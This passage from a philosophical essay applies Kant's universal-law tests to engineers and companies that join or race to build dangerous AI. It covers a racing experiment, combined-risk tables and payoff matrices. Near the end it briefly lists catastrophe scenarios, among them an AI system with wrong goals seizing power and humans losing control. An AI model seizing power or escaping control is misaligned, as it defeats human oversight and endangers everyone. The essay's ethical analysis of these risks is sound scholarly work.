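The same pattern can appear among companies. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses it in a story about OpenMind, a fictional company that is trying to create a working emulation of a human brain in 2080. The emulation, Emma, very probably has experiences and interests. To make her safe, OpenMind confines, watches and deceives her and reshapes her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that this wrongs her.

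Bradley and Saad then consider a defence that OpenMind could give. If it treated Emma ethically, it would fall behind its rivals, and less ethical companies would capture the market and treat emulated minds far worse. This defence combines the race maxim with the safer-hands maxim. They reply that it has "a perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acted on it, they would all strengthen the competition they use to justify themselves. If they all treated their emulations well instead, that competition would weaken and the defence would lose its basis.

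Bradley and Saad do not claim that this refutes the defence. They allow that its self-fulfilling character "may not decisively show that it is unacceptable", because the ethics of technological races is difficult. I think they are right to be cautious. If even one serious rival would mistreat its emulations whatever OpenMind did, the defence would be at least partly independently true, as the excuse is when there are ten enthusiasts. They add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to the race. A leading company does more than others to set the pace, whereas the hundred people in the example are interchangeable and have no such burden.

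The number of competitors matters too. In the full world, one person can leave without affecting anyone else's excuse, because each person who remains still has ninety-eight others who would build the technology. Suppose instead that there are only two companies, each building solely to keep the other from getting there first. If one visibly and permanently stopped, the other would have no rival to beat and so, by its own maxim, no reason to continue. Each company would therefore stop if it saw the other stop for good, although each can point to the other's laboratory as evidence that the other would build the technology anyway.

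The word "anyway" is harder to justify for a company than for an engineer. The fact that a rival is building something does not show that it would still build if nobody were racing it. The excuse is true if the rival wants the profits or thinks the technology is beneficial. The rival might also continue out of caution if it cannot check whether a competitor has really stopped. An engineer in a large industry can usually ignore these possibilities, because her refusal is unlikely to change anybody else's reasons.

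One counterpart to the empty world is a world where every company stops building. In the actual world, nobody can bring that about alone, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit objected to principles that tell people to act as if they already lived in such an ideal world.

### An experiment on racing

How far people's choices depend on their rivals' choices is partly an empirical question. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing one competitor, and in every round both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development.

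A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

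A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in it, and the more often she had chosen Unsafe, the more likely this was. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups.

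The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but found that they did not. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model implied.

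The strongest other pattern they found was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their competitor had done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the competitor chose Unsafe as after the competitor chose Safe. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

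The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is even less certain. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the difference was significant only when the researchers controlled for each player's first move. They describe all these findings as exploratory associations, not causal effects.

Players who began with Unsafe, before seeing any of their competitor's moves, also tended to choose it more often later, although this link weakened once the analysis included the competitor's moves. So some players may have resembled the enthusiasts, and others the people whose choices depend on what everyone else does. The experiment doesn't show how many players were of each kind, and much of the variation from round to round remained unexplained.

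Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled a version of the race in which some players copy whatever their competitor did in the previous round, which is close to following the reciprocal maxim. Two copiers who both begin with Safe stay safe for the whole race, and two who both begin with Unsafe stay unsafe. If one begins with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round. The same rule therefore leads to different races depending on the players' opening moves.

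In the model, starting with Safe and then copying the other player did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while always choosing Unsafe did well when it was 10%. The players in the experiment bore that risk themselves, and only if they won or tied. An engineer who joins a dangerous AI project, or a company that races to build one, also puts other people at risk. Players might be more or less willing to copy an unsafe competitor if strangers could lose too.

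## Is a world where everyone joins incoherent?

The engineer can now apply the contradiction in conception test and ask whether the world in which everyone joins contains a contradiction.

Commentators disagree about what counts as a contradiction here. Korsgaard sorts their answers into three readings, which she calls logical, teleological and practical. Passages in Kant support each one, and she suspects that he did not notice the differences. The choice of reading hardly matters for the false promise, but it does matter for killing and for some versions of the excuse.

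### Could everyone do it?

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would be inconceivable in a world where everyone acted on the maxim. The borrower's maxim fails because he would have to imagine everyone making a kind of promise that no longer existed.

This works only where there is a practice to destroy. Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of the logical reading, imagined a woman who resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds, and he conceded that every mother could follow this rule. He therefore used the contradiction in will test to condemn it. Korsgaard objects that Kant connects that test with wide duties, whereas the duty not to kill a child is strict, and the law may rightly enforce it.

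Building a dangerous machine is a natural action, as killing is, so universal use cannot make it inconceivable.

The universal law can avoid contradiction even when a project has only ten places for a hundred people, because it need only be that each of them accepts a place if offered one. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley raised a similar problem about "succor the poor", which seems to contradict itself because no poor people would be left if everyone obeyed it. On behalf of the logical reading, Korsgaard replies that the maxim is to help those who need help. People can still hold it when nobody needs help, and it then "merely gives one nothing to do". Likewise, the ninety people without an offer can hold the gain maxim without acting on it.

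On this reading, it makes no difference that the technology might kill everyone. *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* (Kleingeld 2019) discusses Barbara Herman's argument about people who kill whenever they need to in order to get what they want. Herman thinks a world full of such people would be violent but conceivable, and remarks that Hobbes described it in some detail. A world where engineers build something that eventually kills them is also conceivable, and people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are asking us to conceive of it.

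### Natural purposes

A contradiction is easier to find on the teleological reading. In its simplest version, a maxim fails if it turns an instinct or a type of action against its natural purpose. Kant seems to argue this way about suicide. He thinks self-love exists to further life, so a nature where it regularly led people to end their lives would contradict itself. One could argue similarly that curiosity and the wish to earn a living exist to keep people alive and well, so a law under which these motives led everyone to build something that might kill them all would turn the motives against their purpose.

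Korsgaard answers on the suicide's behalf that he has not accepted the natural purpose of the instinct of self-preservation. He does not plan to use the instinct and may not care whether anyone has it, so he can will a world without it. The engineer can say the same about the natural purpose of curiosity. The argument from natural purposes also doesn't need the universal law, since a machine that goes against nature's purposes does so even if only one group ever builds it.

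H. J. Paton, the main defender of the teleological reading, had a subtler version. He asked whether someone who aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could will the maxim as a law of human nature. A project whose own builders think it might end in catastrophe does not look like part of such a harmony. But Korsgaard points out that Paton can condemn the false promise only by assuming that the harmony needs promises. To condemn the engineer, he would have to assume that the harmony does not need her project, and enthusiasts who think the benefits outweigh the risks would deny that.

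### Would the plan still work?

Korsgaard favours the practical reading and applies it by imagining that the act has become the standard way of achieving the agent's purpose. Suppose everyone cheated on a university's entrance examination. The university would admit many incompetent students and start choosing students in some other way, so cheating would no longer get anyone in. Cheating works only as an exception, because other people's honesty keeps the examination in use.

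Her main argument for this reading rests on the link between willing an end and willing the means. It is a specifically practical contradiction to will an end and also will that your means to it should fail. The borrower reasons that "if you want some ready cash, you ought to make a false promise", but he also wills a world in which a false promise would not get him the cash.

The engineer's corresponding thought is that if you want interesting, well-paid work, you ought to take a job on a dangerous project. This is still good advice in the full world, where all hundred people join, so the gain maxim seems to pass.

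If everyone in her position wanted a place, she would face more competition and perhaps a lower salary. But this is true of any popular career, and it does not make popular careers wrong. Someone might adapt the examination argument by predicting that frightened governments would ban the projects if everyone joined them, but Kleingeld leaves that kind of forecast out of the universalized world.

### The murdered rival

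Korsgaard has another argument, which concerns killing. Suppose you are second in line for a job and are thinking of murdering the candidate ahead of you. If this were the standard way of getting a job, anyone who wanted yours would murder you. Your purpose was to have the job, which requires staying alive.

Korsgaard admits that the example is silly but takes a serious point from it, drawing on Mill. He argued that nothing beyond the pleasure of the moment would be worth much to us if whoever happened to be stronger could take it away. Korsgaard concludes that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. Someone who uses violence to get an ordinary good wills a world in which he could not count on keeping it.

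The engineer also wants things that last. She may be saving for a house, and she can have a reputation only while there are people to admire her. If everyone joined and the project were certain to kill everyone within a year, she would lose most of what she joined to get.

Real projects carry a risk, though, and a risk does not obviously defeat a purpose. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade would be a little over 1% a year. People take jobs such as test flying for the pay, knowing they might die, and we don't accuse them of contradicting themselves.

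On the other hand, the murderer's universalized world also contains only a risk. Some people there would keep their jobs for years because nobody else happened to want those jobs. They would still lack security, since a person can lack security without being certain to lose anything. So the argument carries over to some extent, but how far depends on how much danger is compatible with security, and it is hard to see how to set a non-arbitrary threshold.

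The security argument also depends on where the danger comes from. The murderer is in danger because other people act on his maxim, but in the case with ten enthusiasts, the engineer is in much the same danger whether or not everyone adopts hers. If the machine is sure to kill her, her savings plan is foolish with or without a universal law. The security argument properly applies only when the excuse is self-fulfilling.

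Kleingeld doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose. The same doubt applies to an engineer who joins only to see whether the thing can be built. She has what she wants on the day it works, even if it kills her the next day. Korsgaard concedes that the security argument doesn't help with killing for revenge either, because the killer wants an immediate result. It would be strange if Kant's test were harder on an engineer saving for her old age than on one who would risk everyone's life to satisfy her curiosity, which is a reason not to rely much on the security argument.

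### If everyone were careful

The safer-hands maxim has a more generous purpose, to make the outcome less bad, and universal adoption might even achieve it. If everyone shared that purpose, perhaps nobody would be careless, and no place would go to a less careful replacement. People acting on the maxim would then have no one less careful to keep out.

Korsgaard's practical answer to "succor the poor" also applies here. People give to the poor to relieve their need, and a world without poverty meets that aim better than charity does. Similarly, someone who joins to keep careless people out has what she wants if there are none to keep out.

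This answer assumes that the danger comes from carelessness. If nobody knows how to control the finished system, a laboratory staffed entirely by careful people might still build it, perhaps because they all wanted the pay, and lose control of it. The outcome would be as bad as the one the safer-hands maxim was meant to prevent, even though there were no careless people to keep out.

Whether the maxim defeats itself depends on who keeps the project going. Suppose again that there are a hundred people and the project needs ten, but now six of the people are reckless and will join whatever happens. The other ninety-four will each join only to keep someone less careful from taking the place. The company hires the most careful applicants first, so each person it hires can truthfully say that someone less careful would have taken her place.

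Six reckless people cannot build the machine by themselves. The project goes ahead only because careful people are willing to join, each hoping to make the outcome less bad. If even the most careful team would leave the world worse off than no project would, the careful people have together caused the harm that each of them wanted to reduce, and the maxim fails on the practical reading.

If there are ten reckless people, the result changes, because the project would go ahead even if every careful person refused. The careful people achieve their purpose by joining if their care reduces the harm. If it doesn't, they fail because they were mistaken about the facts, not because of universal adoption.

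One could object that even when only six people are reckless, each careful engineer makes the outcome slightly better than the next applicant would have, so her purpose succeeds. A possible reply comes from *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*, in which Korsgaard discusses a student in Dostoevsky's novel who imagines killing an old pawnbroker to stop her from doing harm. Griffiths, whose argument Korsgaard considers, says that the killer's broader purpose is to make people happier. If everyone killed people they considered harmful, everybody would fear being next, and people would not be happier. A single killing might still add a little happiness in that frightened world, but Griffiths considers how the universal practice affects the purpose. If that is the right way to apply the practical reading, the careful engineers' maxim fails too.

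Korsgaard thinks Kant has a better argument against the murder, which is that the old woman has a right not to be killed. Griffiths's argument explains how the killer wrongs everybody by acting on a principle that would make them all insecure, but not why he wrongs her in particular. The argument about careful engineers has a similar gap. It shows that they may defeat their own purpose, but not whether they wrong the people the machine endangers.

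### Only one can be first

If every developer builds in order to get there first, nearly all of them will fail. That alone does not make universal adoption of the race maxim a practical contradiction. In chess, both players try to win and at most one of them does, yet there is nothing wrong with playing to win.

Philosophers call a permissible maxim that fails Kant's tests a false negative. For example, someone might play tennis at ten on Sundays because the courts are empty then, although they would be full if everyone did it. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the example of a person who decides to withdraw all his savings on 15 April. It sorts such cases into three groups and argues that we can deal with them by stating the maxims properly, for instance by adding a condition, or by testing them properly. The tennis player's maxim is presumably to play when the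 courts are free, which everyone can do.

Chess doesn't need an added condition. On the practical reading, an act is wrong if it works only as an exception, and good play is still the way to win when both players are trying to play well. Likewise, building quickly is still the way to be first when all the rivals are building quickly. A developer who adopts the race maxim already expects its rivals to build, since the maxim applies only when they would. Universal adoption wouldn't surprise the developer, and the maxim passes.

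There is no logical contradiction either. The universal law is that everyone builds to keep their rivals from finishing first, and it doesn't require that everyone succeed. Even if it did, the developers could all succeed by finishing at the same time or by never finishing.

A race to build a dangerous technology still seems worse than a game of chess. Kleingeld asks how Kant could praise competitive games while condemning the egoist who puts his own interests first. She answers that players pursue their interests with their opponents' consent and within rules, which must themselves be justifiable. She expects that Kant would oppose games that let contestants deliberately maim or kill each other. Kant allowed competition between countries on similar terms, within a rightful legal order.

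AI developers have agreed on few rules for their race, and most of the people they might endanger have not agreed to take part. These are good reasons to treat the race differently from chess, but they do not create a contradiction in conception, because a race without rules or consent is as conceivable as one with both.

The purpose behind getting there first may be harder to universalize. Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to be able to answer a German bomb, so their concern was safety. Suppose a developer's real maxim is to build a technology to be safe from rivals who would build it anyway. If the technology endangers even its builders, everyone could end up less safe if they all acted on this maxim. The developers would then defeat their own purpose, as the careful engineers did. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons kept the peace will deny that this happened with the bomb, so the verdict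 depends on the technology.

### Who stops first?

The reciprocal maxim also has two versions, because "if the others stop" is ambiguous. It may mean that a developer will stop at the same time as the others. Everyone can act on that maxim and stop, which lowers the danger without giving anyone a lead. Everyone can also act on it and continue. The maxim's purpose then fails, but the universal law doesn't cause the failure, since it also allows them all to stop.

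A developer may mean instead that it will stop only after the others have stopped. If every developer followed this policy, nobody would go first and they would all continue. Such a world is conceivable, so the maxim passes on the logical reading. It fails on the practical reading because the developers want to lower the danger and their shared policy prevents them from doing so. With "succor the poor", universal adoption removed the occasion for acting by solving the problem, whereas here the occasion for stopping never arises and the problem remains.

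### A contradiction between two acts of will

Kleingeld thinks commentators have looked for the contradiction in the wrong place. Kant says that we must be able to will our maxim "at the same time" as a universal law, and she points out that commentators often leave those words out when they restate his principle. In her view, we should ask whether a person can will to act on a maxim herself and at the same time will that it be a universal law. If the two conflict, the result is what Kleingeld calls a volitional self-contradiction. For example, someone contradicts herself in this way if she wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody, herself included, eat chocolate.

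The borrower wills to get money by a method that his own law would make impossible. The man who refuses to help others wants help for himself but also wills a world in which nobody gives any.

In a reply to another critic, Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld adds that the contradiction appears only when someone reflects on whether her maxim is permissible. So an engineer who joins a dangerous project need not have an inconsistent will, even if her maxim is impermissible, because she may want one rule for herself and another for everyone else.

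Walschots (2023), in *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, agrees that a will can contradict itself but questions how the contradiction arises. If a maxim makes no sense as a universal law, he argues, the first mistake is trying to will it as one. Since nobody can will such a law, it is unclear why someone who tries must be willing the opposite of her own maxim. He also thinks the example of refusing help works only if we assume the man wants his own happiness, although Kleingeld presents her reading as free of such assumptions.

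Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, answers the first point with an analogy. A learner who can't start the engine fails the driving test, not a separate engine-starting test. Likewise, the borrower's maxim fails the single requirement that one be able to act on it and at the same time will it as a law, and it fails because the law is incoherent.

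She partly accepts Walschots's point about happiness. She now says that the universal law may also conflict with what every finite rational being wills, namely the means to its present and possible future ends. She does not count this as an extra purpose, because willing the means is part of willing any end. This seems a good answer, but it complicates her reading, because the contradiction no longer has to be between a maxim and the same maxim as a universal law.

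None of this gives the engineer a contradiction in conception. She wills to join and wills that everyone in her position join, which includes her. Nothing in the gain maxim requires other people to stay out. Kleingeld also denies that a maxim must include a purpose, citing Kant's example of a resolution to "endure no insult unavenged". If Kleingeld is right, we could test the excuse without asking what the engineer hopes to get from the job. Her maxim would be to join whenever someone else would do the work anyway, and everyone could act on that too.

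Kleingeld's reading may change the verdict on the safer-hands maxim. The careful engineers defeated their purpose because there were six reckless people instead of ten and because the machine was harmful even in the best hands. The maxim contains neither fact, so Kleingeld, who builds the universalized world from the maxim alone, would probably find no contradiction at this stage. The developer who will stop only after the others fares worse, because it follows from the maxim alone that nobody goes first. Such a developer wills to stop in a way that would be impossible if every developer followed the same maxim.

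Kleingeld's reading also suggests that passing the test on the practical reading means less than it seems to. She notes that a maxim of killing a few people without their consent to save a larger number would pass, because more people would survive if everyone acted on it. She thinks it fails at the second stage, since anyone acting on it would have to will that others kill them under the same conditions. The safer-hands maxim also aims at less harm overall, so it can pass on the practical reading even if no one asks whether the people at risk have consented.

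A maxim that passes the contradiction in conception test may still fail the contradiction in will test. Herman worried that if killing for convenience failed only the second test, Kant would have to allow it occasionally, as he allows people occasionally not to help. Kleingeld replies that only people with good maxims have this latitude. A medical student who is committed to helping others may put off helping for a week to study for her exams, but her brother, whose policy is never to help, may not act on that policy even once.

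If this is right, the engineer could not act on the gain maxim just this once if it failed the second test.

The teleological reading yields no verdict on any of the four maxims until someone shows that the people acting on them share the relevant natural purpose. The verdicts on the other readings follow.

| Maxim | Logical | Practical | Volitional self-contradiction (first stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
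| Gain | Passes | Passes, unless she wants something lasting, disaster is nearly certain and the project depends on the excuse | Passes |
| Safer-hands | Passes | Fails if the project is harmful in any hands and needs careful people to go ahead; otherwise passes | Probably passes |
| Race | Passes | Passes, but may fail if the real purpose is safety | Passes |
| Reciprocal, all stopping together | Passes | Passes | Passes |
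| Reciprocal, each waiting for the others | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |

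## Could a rational agent will a world where everyone joins?

The engineer's gain maxim mostly passes the contradiction in conception test, as does the maxim of Kant's comfortable man who refuses to help anyone. His maxim fails only the contradiction in will test, because he wills a world without help while also willing something that may require it. To apply that test to the engineer, we have to find something that she must will, whatever her tastes, and that universal joining would take from her.

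The test can't depend on an engineer's actual wishes. If it did, an engineer who hopes for grandchildren might fail while a colleague who cares little about the future passed, and Kant wants everyone to get the same answer. Nor can we say that rational people oppose disasters because disasters are bad, since that would be circular.

### What any rational agent must will

Korsgaard looks for purposes that belong to the will itself. She suggests two: being generally effective in pursuing one's ends, and being free to adopt and pursue new ones. Whatever people want, they want their efforts to work, and because their wants may change, they have reason to keep other ends open. People would be less effective and less free in a world without mutual aid or developed talents, which is how Korsgaard would explain the duties to help others and to develop one's own abilities. She offers this only as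 a sketch and leaves open which purposes are essential and how to show that they are.

These purposes, unlike the borrower's wish for cash, need not appear in the agent's maxim. So the engineer cannot pass this time by pointing out that she would still get her salary if everyone joined.

Barbara Herman had a similar idea in "Murder and Mayhem" (1989), which discusses killing for convenience. As Kleingeld explains, Herman thinks that anyone who wills anything must will the conditions she needs to go on choosing and acting. One of these conditions is that other people treat her existence as a limit on what they may do. If she wills a world where everyone kills for convenience, she wills that others not treat her existence as a limit.

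Herman does not put all violence in this category. According to *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, she thinks deceiving or threatening someone is an attempt to take over that person's will, and that such maxims already fail the contradiction in conception test. Killing someone who is merely in the way leaves the victim's will alone but destroys the body it depends on. In her words, "Coercion involves an attack on agency; violence, an attack on its conditions."

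*Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered* (Piper 2012) credits Onora O'Neill with originally developing the two contradiction tests. Starting from the people vulnerable to the killer, O'Neill argues that victims cannot will their killers' maxims, so not everyone can will a law of killing for convenience. Kleingeld thinks Herman could reply that everyone might will the maxim if they assessed it without knowing who would kill whom.

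### If catastrophe were certain

Suppose that if everyone joined, somebody would certainly build a system that killed everybody. The engineer must will that she remain able to pursue her ends, but she would also be willing a law under which nobody could pursue any end. This contradiction in will is more complete than the one in Kant's example of refusing to help others, because a person without help can still do many things for herself.

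The argument does not depend on which account of essential purposes is right, because extinction would defeat every purpose on each list. The reply Kleingeld suggests to O'Neill also fails here. People in a world of universal killing might not know who the victims would be, but extinction would kill everyone, including the builders.

A permanent loss of control over AI is a less clear case, because survivors might still choose their meals, friends and hobbies. Whether they would lose the freedom to adopt new ends depends on how much choice the AI systems leave them.

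The engineer may object that enthusiasts would build the system anyway, so the catastrophe would happen with or without her law. She may be right about the real world. But if we construct the imagined world from the content of her maxim alone, as Kleingeld recommends, it contains no enthusiasts. Everyone who joins does so because enough others will, so the danger comes from the law itself.

### Jonas on the end of humanity

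The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that Kant's test could not rule out even certain extinction. In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that earlier moral theories assumed human action had a short reach. Their rules concerned people who lived at the same time and dealt with one another, so "the ethical universe is composed of contemporaries". The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate over generations and may be irreversible. Jonas thought this called for new principles, not just new applications of the old ones.

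Jonas reads Kant's principle as a matter of logic. We take a community of acting rational beings as given and ask whether they could all adopt a practice without self-contradiction. Jonas finds no contradiction in the idea that humanity might one day cease to exist, so he concludes that the test cannot rule this out. In his own answer, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he tried to demonstrate that "humanity ought to be". He thought the demonstration had to rest on metaphysics because it had to explain why existence is better than non-existence. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* examines this attempt critically.

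Jonas is right about the contradiction in conception test, at least on the logical reading, but he leaves out the agent's own purposes. The engineer can conceive of humanity ceasing to exist without contradicting herself, but she cannot coherently will to keep pursuing her purposes and also will a law that would stop her.

His objection is stronger if the catastrophe is far away. Suppose a project is harmless for two hundred years and then kills everyone. Nobody alive today would lose her agency, so an argument that relies on the engineer's need for her continued agency would not rule the project out. A Kantian could answer that a law of nature holds at all times, so the people alive in two hundred years are among the rational agents who must be able to will it. They would be victims in O'Neill's sense and could not will it.

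This answer does not cover people who never come to exist. If everyone peacefully decided not to have children, humanity would eventually die out, but nobody would be a victim. Jonas seems right that there is no contradiction here under Kant's test, or at least none that Korsgaard's or Herman's account makes obvious. This gives the engineer little comfort, because the catastrophe she fears would kill people who are already alive.

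### Ten projects, each with a small risk

Nobody knows that AI will kill everyone, so the case where catastrophe is certain is only a starting point. Suppose the engineer thinks her project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. She may find that risk tolerable, particularly if she thinks somebody else would take it in her place.

In the universalized world, though, there may be more than one project. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. With a 5% risk per project, it is about 40%.

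| Risk of each project | One project | Ten projects | Fifty projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

The figures assume that the risks are independent. If all the projects used the same method, and it either worked for all or failed for all, ten projects would be no more dangerous than one. But competition could make each project riskier. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against national races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. It assumes that racing means giving up some safety for speed. If ten projects raced and this raised the risk of each from 2% to 5%, the combined risk would more than double.

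They also point out that things could go wrong in several ways. An AI system with the wrong goals could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient one to do so. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Rapid changes could weaken society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lost control. These scenarios rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. Some could happen long after the first AGI. But not all of them would end human agency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad.

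The universal law does not by itself make catastrophe practically certain. A law of nature would still apply after ten projects, and the table shows the risk rising as the number of projects grows. But concluding that catastrophe is practically certain assumes that people never learn to make such projects safer. It also requires a forecast of how many projects there would be, which the maxim does not supply.

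Published estimates of the risk vary a good deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field) are often around 5%. It also cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A survey published in 2016 gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if states race, but acknowledge significant uncertainty in the underlying studies.

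These are opinions, and the surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. They also concern AI as a whole, so we should compare them with the total for all ten projects, not the 2% for one. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is in the same range.

### How much risk contradicts the will?

One could say that a contradiction arises only if the agent's end is certain to be defeated. A mountaineer who wants to live does not will her own death by accepting some chance of it, and likewise the engineer does not will a catastrophe by accepting an 18% chance of one.

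This answer would also let Kant's comfortable man pass the test, since a healthy, rich and lucky man might never need help. In *What If Everybody Did That?*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Crawford (2002) sees a loophole here for anyone confident of getting what he wants by his own abilities. Kant's example works only if the possibility of needing help is enough to make the man fail the test.

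The comfortable man may never need help, but under his law he would get none if he did. The engineer is in a similar position. If everyone acts on the gain maxim, then everyone is willing to endanger her whenever they want the work and the project would go ahead without them. She cannot know whether this will kill her, but she knows that nobody treats her existence as a limit on what they may do. On Herman's account, that may already conflict with what she must will.

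Taken alone, Herman's condition rules out too much. Everyone who drives to work puts other people at some risk, yet a rational agent can will a world with cars in it. The condition therefore cannot mean that nobody may ever endanger anybody, and we still need a way to distinguish AI projects from commuting.

A threshold would allow tiny risks and rule out large ones. It would be hard to say why 18% was too much and 17% was not, but many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. The engineer would have more trouble deciding which number to compare with the threshold. If the limit were 10%, she could say that her own project was well below it, but so could everyone at the other nine projects, even though the combined risk of all ten would exceed it. Since she has to will the law and not just her own act, the total seems to be the right number.

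Kantians have written little about where the threshold lies. The closest discussion is an argument by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, which Piper reports and criticizes. Millgram observes that people need each other's cooperation but have to act largely in ignorance of what others will do and what they themselves will want later. He concludes that they need others to make exceptions to their rules when little is lost by it, and that a rational agent therefore cannot will to always follow Kant's procedure. Piper rejects this attack on Kant, but the observation about uncertainty is useful. A person who does not know what she will want has a particular reason to avoid an outcome that closes every option. This does not determine how much she should give up to avoid a 2% chance of that outcome.

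A threshold also ignores what people get in return for the risk. A rational agent might will a vaccine programme with a 5% chance of disaster if a plague were about to kill half of humanity, but she would hardly will the same risk to give engineers more interesting jobs.

It seems better, then, to compare the law that everyone joins with the law that everyone refrains. In the illustration, the ten projects bring an 18% risk under the first law and none under the second. If the engineer must will the conditions of her continued agency, the gain maxim fails this comparison, because the first law threatens those conditions for the sake of pay, standing and interesting work, most of which she could find elsewhere.

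But a maxim can pass Kant's test even when a better law is available. Everyone might be happier if people spread their holidays over the year, but that does not make it wrong to go away in August. If we always had to will the best law, Mill would be right that Kant was appealing to consequences. The comparison should therefore be narrower, so that a maxim fails if, as a universal law, it seriously threatens the essential purposes of the will for the sake of something that those purposes do not require. This goes beyond what Kant says and leaves "seriously" vague, but it explains the verdicts on both cars and vaccines.

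The safer-hands maxim does better by this standard, since its purpose is to reduce the danger. If a system is going to exist whatever anyone does, a rational agent would want careful people to build it. But the maxim runs into difficulty when careful people's willingness to join creates more projects. Ten careful projects with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%, compared with about 14% for three careless projects with a 5% risk each. The maxim may therefore increase the total danger even while making each project safer.

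### The cures that would not come

Dangerous technologies can also protect agency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they grant that AGI that people could control and used well might cure diseases, counteract ageing, speed up economic growth and improve decision-making. If so, having it sooner would be better, other things being equal.

Disease and poverty, like violence, prevent people from pursuing their ends. Korsgaard's essential purposes therefore support building the technology as well as avoiding it, and so does Kant's duty to help others. If everyone refrained from all dangerous projects, some people would die of illnesses that the projects could have cured. The defender of the excuse can say that this is the world a rational agent cannot will.

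Suppose a patient will die within two years unless AI research produces a cure. If everyone refrains, she is certain to die and so lose her agency. If everyone joins, she faces an 18% chance of catastrophe but has some chance of living. If only her own survival counted, she could reasonably prefer that everyone join, while a healthy young person might not. The test would then give them different answers.

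Crawford raises a broader objection of this kind. He argues that if the test appeals to each person's own need for help or safety, it becomes a prudential rule of helping others so that they will help you. He traces the complaint to Schopenhauer, who thought that egoism lay behind Kant's principle. A Kantian would naturally reply that the essential purposes belong to any rational will, whatever its circumstances. The healthy, lucky man has to set aside his luck when he considers a law of not helping, and the patient has to set aside her diagnosis. Both should ask what they would will if they might be sick or well, and needed cures as much as protection from disaster.

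Such a person has a reason to give more weight to the disaster. If a disease kills some people, others can still look for a cure and share it with later generations, but nobody can recover from extinction. She also doesn't have to choose between joining now and refraining forever. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. It was published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. A law like that would delay the technology without ruling it out, though the delay would still be a terrible loss for those who die in the meantime.

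People disagree about whether waiting would help. Some in the industry think researchers have to build dangerous AI to learn how to make it safe, in which case a pause would also delay the safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. They add that laws, treaties and institutions take time to develop, however capable the AI is. These arguments seem enough to show that delay has some value, but not how much.

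The case from cures is therefore an argument against a law of never taking dangerous work, but a much weaker one against a law of waiting until the danger is lower. It also gives little support to the engineer's own reasoning, because she would take the job even if the project cured nothing.

### Which world the racers would prefer

The race maxim is harder to judge because the people who act on it think they are protecting themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse their situation with payoff matrices, tables that give the value of each outcome to two rivals. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing and revise them in stages. Only the order of the numbers matters.

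| Assumptions | Neither races | Both race | One races alone: the racer | One races alone: the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperation is possible and brings further benefits | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

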